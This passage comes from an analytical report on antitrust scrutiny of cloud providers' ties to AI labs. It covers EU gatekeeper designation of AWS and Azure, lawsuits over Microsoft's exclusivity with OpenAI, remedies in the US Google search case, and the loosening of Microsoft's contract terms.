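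On 25 June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft its preliminary view that it should designate both anyway, because AWS and Azure are the two largest clouds in the EU and an important gateway between businesses and their customers (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). The Commission aims to finish such investigations within twelve months, but that period ended in November 2026, apparently without a final decision.

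Designation could matter to the labs because the DMA forbids a gatekeeper to use non-public data that business users generate on its service to compete with them. If the rule covered data on Claude's sales through Bedrock, Amazon could not use that data to plan Ergo. It is uncertain whether the rule would cover it. Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act* explains that the third investigation may lead the Commission to rewrite some duties for clouds.

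Neither the British nor the European inquiry proposed special rules for Google Cloud. The Open Markets Institute, a campaign group, has asked the European Commission to investigate it too, arguing that its links with Google's search and AI businesses matter more than its market share. The criticism is fair if the concern is rivalry with AI labs, because Google has the strongest competing models and the most uses for its own chips, while authorities chose AWS and Azure largely because of their size.

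### Lawsuits over Microsoft's exclusivity

On 13 October 2025 a group of ChatGPT Plus subscribers sued Microsoft in a federal court in California. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that Microsoft used its exclusive contract with OpenAI to restrict OpenAI's computing power, which kept ChatGPT's prices high. They say its prices per token reached 100 to 200 times those of competitors during a price war in February 2025. The plaintiffs asked for triple damages and for Microsoft to sell or separate its generative AI business, according to Mealey's *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025).

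The theory is coherent, because a cloud that is a lab's only supplier can limit what the lab produces. The price comparison is weak evidence for it. OpenAI may have charged more than a cheap competitor because people preferred ChatGPT or because its models cost more to run. Microsoft's revenue share and stake also gave it a reason not to drive OpenAI's customers away. The plaintiffs have a better argument when they say that the restriction loosened in June 2025, when OpenAI began to buy computing from Google (PYMNTS's *Microsoft Hit with Antitrust Lawsuit Over AI Pricing and OpenAI Deal* (2025)). A court could compare prices and usage limits before and after that date, though new models and competitors arrived in the same months.

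At a hearing in April 2026, Microsoft called the alleged injury indirect and speculative and asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to dismiss the case or send it to private arbitration, Miller (2026) reported. By late September, Pitts had refused arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. At this stage a judge decides only whether the complaint makes a valid legal case, so Pitts has not ruled on whether Microsoft restricted OpenAI's computing or whether that raised prices.

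Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, has also sued OpenAI and Microsoft. He lost a claim about OpenAI's charitable purpose. In July, a California judge issued an order that could lead to a hearing of his antitrust claims about the two companies' alliance (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*).

### The Google search case

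The US government's case against Google concerns search, but the remedies also cover AI. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, mainly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. Chatbots were almost absent when the case began in 2020, but by the time Mehta chose remedies they had become a possible rival to search, and Google could have used similar contracts to spread Gemini.

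The final judgment of 5 December 2025 bans exclusive distribution deals for the Gemini app as well as for Google Search. Google also has to share some search data with qualified competitors, which may include AI companies. According to Winston & Strawn (2025), the six-year framework avoids forced breakups and rules on product design.

Judge Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia refused two requests that would have affected Google's role as a cloud provider and investor. The first was for advance notice of new AI investments. The Justice Department had originally wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, but asked for notice instead in March 2025, after Anthropic objected that a sale would make it harder to raise money. Mehta found that the notice requirement had no connection with the conduct that broke the law. The second request was for a ban on favouring Google's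 own products, for which he found no legal or factual basis. Google has since invested far more in Anthropic.

Both sides have appealed, Google to overturn the whole decision and the government to get stronger remedies. The government filed its main brief on 21 October 2026, when the court had not yet scheduled a hearing (the Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026)). PPC Land reported that OpenAI is among the outsiders that have filed briefs.

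In another outside brief, *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*, the campaign group American Economic Liberties Project argues that Anthropic, which Mehta had seen as a possible challenger to Google, has retreated from consumer products while promising to spend heavily on Google's cloud and chips. Anthropic does depend on Google, but it also earns a great deal from businesses, which is reason enough to concentrate on them.

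### Why Microsoft's contract loosened

No authority or court ordered Microsoft to give up its exclusive rights over OpenAI. Regulators may still have influenced Microsoft, because a company under investigation has a reason to drop terms that attract attention. The table shows the main changes and the pressure Microsoft was under at the time.

| Change | Pressure at the time | Commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
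| July 2024: Microsoft gives up its observer seat on OpenAI's board | US and UK inquiries open | None obvious |
| January 2025: sole supply becomes a right of first refusal | FTC staff report four days earlier; CMA inquiry open | OpenAI wanted more capacity than Microsoft would build |
| October 2025: Microsoft gives up first refusal | Subscribers' lawsuit two weeks earlier | OpenAI orders $250 billion more of Azure |
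| April 2026: Microsoft gives up exclusive sales | FTC investigation active; court hearing 18 days earlier | Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a revenue share |

Microsoft's observer seat on OpenAI's board is the clearest case of regulatory influence. The seat gave Microsoft information but no vote, so Microsoft lost little by giving it up, and authorities look for this kind of right when they assess control. Reuters reported at the time that Microsoft left to fend off antitrust scrutiny. Microsoft said it no longer needed the seat because the new board had made progress.

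The later changes have better commercial explanations. OpenAI and Microsoft had signed a preliminary agreement in September 2025, before the subscribers sued. The April 2026 change also settled Microsoft's dispute with Amazon and OpenAI. Regulators may have made Microsoft more willing to settle, but OpenAI's need for more chips and customers would probably have led to similar terms anyway.

Anthropic faced the same FTC study and British reviews, but it had already used its bargaining position to avoid exclusive terms. Regulators have had their clearest effect on the cloud providers' egress fees, which matter much more to a bank with years of stored records than to an AI lab that rents a gigawatt of chips.
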